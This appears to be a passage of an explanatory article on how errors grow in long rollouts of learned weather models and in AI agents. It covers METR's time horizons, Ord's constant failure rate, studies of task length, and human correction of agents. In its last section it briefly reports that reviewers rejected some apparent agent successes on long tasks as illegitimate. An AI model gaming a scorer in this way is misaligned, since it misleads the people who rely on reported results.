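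Lehmann and colleagues disturbed the input far more strongly, with random noise as large as each variable's normal variation. Over the first ten days, the difference between the noisy and clean rollouts fell and then rose. The models first removed noise that doesn't resemble weather, leaving a slightly different but plausible weather state. The two rollouts then diverged. The same model can thus shrink one kind of error and amplify another, as expected from the theory of chaotic systems.

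The models differed in how well they recovered. Aurora, a large transformer, produced realistic weather even when the researchers started it from a picture of a cat. SFNO, a Fourier network adapted to the sphere, recovered from the ordinary noise but not from noise ten times as strong. GraphCast's error grew exponentially from early on. Removing small disturbances helps keep a rollout stable, and it may also be why learned models fail to reproduce the butterfly effect. That link is only suggestive because the noise in this test was many times larger than the disturbances that matter for the butterfly effect.

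### Years of simulated weather

The same researchers ran eight weather models for two years, or 2,920 prediction steps of six hours. The table shows how many days passed before the forecast of air temperature near the ground failed in each of three ways.

| Model | Extremes start to grow exponentially | Seasons disappear | Too much small-scale detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora, SFNO, DLESyM | over 730 | over 730 | over 730 |
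| Pangu-Weather | over 730 | 126 | over 730 |
| GraphCast | 370 | 156 | 37 |
| AIFS | 268 | 516 | 226 |
| FourCastNet | 10 | 15 | 11 |
| FuXi | 5 | 109 | 12 |

The dates differ for other variables. In AIFS, the height of the 500-hectopascal surface became unstable after 21 days, while sea-level pressure never did. An instability that starts at prediction step 84 need not spoil a forecast that ends at step 40, on day 10, and ECMWF has used AIFS for its daily forecasts since 2025. The first column gives the start of a 30-day period of exponential growth, so a forecast may remain usable for a while after that.

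Pangu-Weather's rollouts stayed stable but settled into a state that hardly changed, probably because the model doesn't receive the date. Most of the other models do, so they get one true input at every step. When the researchers started Aurora and AIFS from January weather but supplied a June date, both models' forecasts shifted to June weather within days. A realistic seasonal cycle is therefore weaker evidence of a good long rollout than it seems, because the date corrects the model at every step.

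Few design choices had consistent effects. A small version of Aurora blew up after 72 days when it was trained to predict the change over six hours instead of the new state. The same switch improved SFNO at short and long range. Lehmann and colleagues also compared checkpoints from their own training runs. None blew up, but the accuracy of the seasonal cycle could differ a lot between consecutive checkpoints and was only moderately correlated with one-step error.

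The climate emulator *ACE2* has run simulations of up to 1,000 years. Its developers had chosen its checkpoint for accuracy in five-year simulations, so these runs don't show how a checkpoint chosen only for the lowest validation loss would perform.

Stability can also depend on where a rollout starts. *Neural general circulation models for weather and climate* (Kochkov and colleagues, 2024) introduced NeuralGCM, which combines a conventional solver for large-scale air flow with a network for smaller processes. As Lehmann and colleagues point out, it completed 40 stable years from only 22 of 37 starting points. A test from just one of those points would have had a 59% chance of suggesting that the model was stable. If the 37 runs were independent, the true share of stable starts could plausibly be between 43% and 74%.

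Stable rollouts can still be wrong. Triton, another weather model, ran for a year, but its forecasts became much smoother after several months. In ten-year rollouts, Aurora and DLESyM made hot extremes too mild.

### How METR measures task length

METR gives AI agents tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and pays skilled people to attempt the same tasks. It measures a task's length by the time people need for it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* stresses that this length is a measure of difficulty, and that agents usually finish several times faster than people.

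The researchers normally run each agent six times per task and fit a curve to its success rate. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, give the formula as

$$\log\frac{p(t)}{1-p(t)} = \alpha - \beta\log_2 t ,$$

where $p(t)$ is the chance of success on a task of length $t$, $\alpha$ reflects the agent's ability, and $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it crosses 80%. The ratio between them depends only on $\beta$ and equals $4^{\ln 2/\beta}$.

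In May 2026, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR estimated that the best public models could complete tasks about 12 hours long with 50% success (5 to 61 hours) and tasks 1.5 hours long with 80% success (50 minutes to 2 hours 40 minutes). It judged that companies' internal models had probably reached at least 16 hours at 50% success and 3 to 4 hours at 80%. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it was using then.

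The 50% range is wide because the suite has few tasks that are hard enough. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, notes that the longest tasks are also more likely to have human times that were estimated rather than measured. The choice of tasks also affects the horizon estimates. GPT-5's 50% horizon rose by 55% when METR expanded its suite in January (METR, 2026). Correcting a mistake in METR's curve fitting lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% (METR, 2026).

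The trend is more robust than the individual estimates. In ErnestScribbler (2026), *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, every variation of the analysis changed the horizon doubling time by less than 10%. But a systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would make every horizon too long or too short by a factor of 2.3.

### A constant rate of failure

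In *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple explanation for METR's early results. An agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, counted in human time, so its success rate halves each time the task gets longer by a fixed amount:

$$p(t) = 2^{-t/T_{50}} .$$

This is the $p^n$ argument applied to minutes instead of tokens. Ord found that it fitted METR's data well, and suggested that longer tasks contain more subtasks, and failing any one of them can make the whole task fail. He left open whether it would hold for other kinds of task.

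The formula puts the 80% horizon at $T_{50}\log_2(1/0.8)$, or about $0.32\,T_{50}$, so the 50% horizon should always be about 3.1 times the 80% horizon. The figures below for o3 and GPT-5, which can be used to check this ratio, are METR's, as tdo (2025) reported them in *tdko's Shortform*.

| | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | any | any | 3.1 |
| o3 | 1 h 32 min | 20 min | 4.6 |
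| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 5.5 |
| Best public models, early 2026 | about 12 h | about 1.5 h | 8 |

All three ratios are too high for a constant failure rate. With a 50% horizon of 12 hours, a constant rate would give 92% success on 90-minute tasks and 6% on 48-hour tasks. METR's curve gives 80% and 28%.

The estimates for the early 2026 models are too uncertain to rule out a constant rate, since true horizons of 8 hours and 2.6 hours would lie within their respective ranges and have the predicted ratio. But Metavert puts the ratio at roughly four to ten across recent models, so the estimates are all above the predicted ratio.

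METR's choice of curve can explain only part of the high ratios. Under a constant failure rate, doubling a task's length at least halves the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure). The odds are 4 at 80% success and 1 at 50%, so at most two doublings bring success from 80% down to 50%. Any curve of METR's type that fits such data closely would therefore have a ratio of at most four. o3's ratio is close enough to four that estimation error could explain the difference, but the ratios of 5.5 and 8 are harder to explain.

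A better defence of Ord's idea is that each task has a constant failure rate but the rates differ between tasks. Suppose an agent's half-life is one hour on half the tasks and 100 hours on the rest. Its average success rate falls to 80% at 44 minutes, mostly because of failures on the hard tasks, and to 50% at 4.9 hours. The second time is nearly seven times the first, even though the failure rate is constant within each task.

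METR's results suggest that the failure rate per minute differs greatly between tasks. Of the tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every task had the same failure rate per minute, six runs would all succeed, or all fail, on no more than about 7% of tasks this long.

So the ratio rules out a single half-life for each agent, but the failure rate could still be constant within each task. This means nobody can safely calculate an agent's 99% horizon from its 50% horizon. Ord's formula puts the 99% horizon at about a seventieth of the 50% horizon, and the observed ratios suggest that it is even shorter.

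### Length and difficulty

The longer tasks in METR's suite differ from the shorter ones in more than length, and they may be harder from the first minute. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how difficult each of 228 tasks was for AI systems. Difficulty rose with human time overall but hardly changed between 2 and 30 minutes. If failures accumulated at a constant rate per minute, difficulty would rise clearly over that range, and an agent that succeeded on 50% of 30-minute tasks would succeed on 95% of 2-minute tasks. They conclude that advancing from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier than advancing from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

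*Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026), the largest study to vary task length, has the same difficulty. It ran ten open models on 396 tasks, for a total of 23,392 runs. Average success with its basic agent software fell from 76% on tasks of up to five minutes to 52% on tasks of two hours or more. The average score for partly completed work fell from 0.90 to 0.44 in software engineering, but only from 0.74 to 0.71 in document processing. A document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only four to eight actions from an agent, whereas a programming task of the same length needs 15 to 25.

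Khanal and colleagues say that success fell faster than a constant failure rate would predict, but their results give more support to a slower fall. They treat tasks of 30 to 120 minutes as four times as long as the short ones, so a model with a short-task success rate of $s$ should succeed on $s^4$ of them. Eight of the ten models did better than that. DeepSeek V3, for instance, succeeded on 85% instead of the predicted 74%. Khanal and colleagues give two examples that did worse than predicted, one on these tasks and the other on medium-length tasks.

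They also attribute part of the decline to errors that persist from one action to the next, because more runs ended before the first subtask was complete. For GLM-4.5 Air, the share of such runs rose from 1% on short tasks to 25% on the longest. Failing that early seems to be better evidence that the task was harder than that errors accumulated. The software also stopped runs that used too many steps or tokens, which would affect long tasks most.

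Success on short tasks still helped predict which models would do well on long ones. Across the ten models, the published averages for the shortest and longest tasks have a rank correlation of 0.80. Much of this correlation comes from the wide gap between the four strongest models and the rest. Among those four, GLM-4.5 Air was first on short tasks and last on the longest.

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) tested nine older models on four artificial tasks in which every step was alike, which removes much of the confusion between length and difficulty. A constant failure rate fitted better than a straight line or a sudden drop in 28 of the 36 combinations of model and task. When Mittal pooled the models and three of the tasks, however, the log-odds of success fell by only 0.44 per doubling of length, whereas a constant failure rate requires a fall of at least 0.69. Pooling alone can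 make success appear to fall more slowly than a constant rate allows, as in the example with two half-lives.

In one of Mittal's tasks, which was closer to real agent work, the model had to follow a hidden chain by calling a tool at every link. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded every time with two or four links, 87% of the time with eight and 13% with sixteen. If the success rate per link were constant, 87% at eight links would imply 76% at sixteen. Success fell much faster than that, and the drop was not foreseeable from the results at two and four links.

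Average accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third of long runs to 0.44 in the last third, which Mittal also takes as evidence that the failure rate rises within a run. But Mittal found that models rarely recover from errors. More runs have therefore already gone wrong by the last third, so average accuracy would fall even if the chance of a first error stayed constant.

### When people can step in

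The agents METR tests work alone on well-specified tasks that a program can score, and even those scores can be too high. On tasks longer than eight hours, according to Metavert, reviewers rejected at least 16% of apparent successes as illegitimate. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested public models on work relevant to AI research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that this update added much longer and more open-ended tasks. In one, models had to design new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. A model that chooses poorly what to test can fail such a task at the start, even if it makes few errors afterwards.

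In company data, the tasks AI agents can complete are much shorter than METR's benchmark suggests. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's results with data from OpenAI and Google on their own work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. The companies' work is messier than METR's tasks, so the gap doesn't show that errors accumulate faster in that work.

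In everyday use, people can also correct an agent before an error spreads, much as observations correct a weather model's background. Suppose an agent has a constant failure rate and a 50% horizon of 12 hours. Without help, it fails half of its 12-hour tasks. If someone checks its work every hour and repairs any mistake, it can finish nearly all of them, with an average of about 0.7 repairs per task. A record of finished work would make the agent look almost perfectly reliable. Counting every repair as a failure would understate its reliability, because the agent might have noticed some of the mistakes itself.
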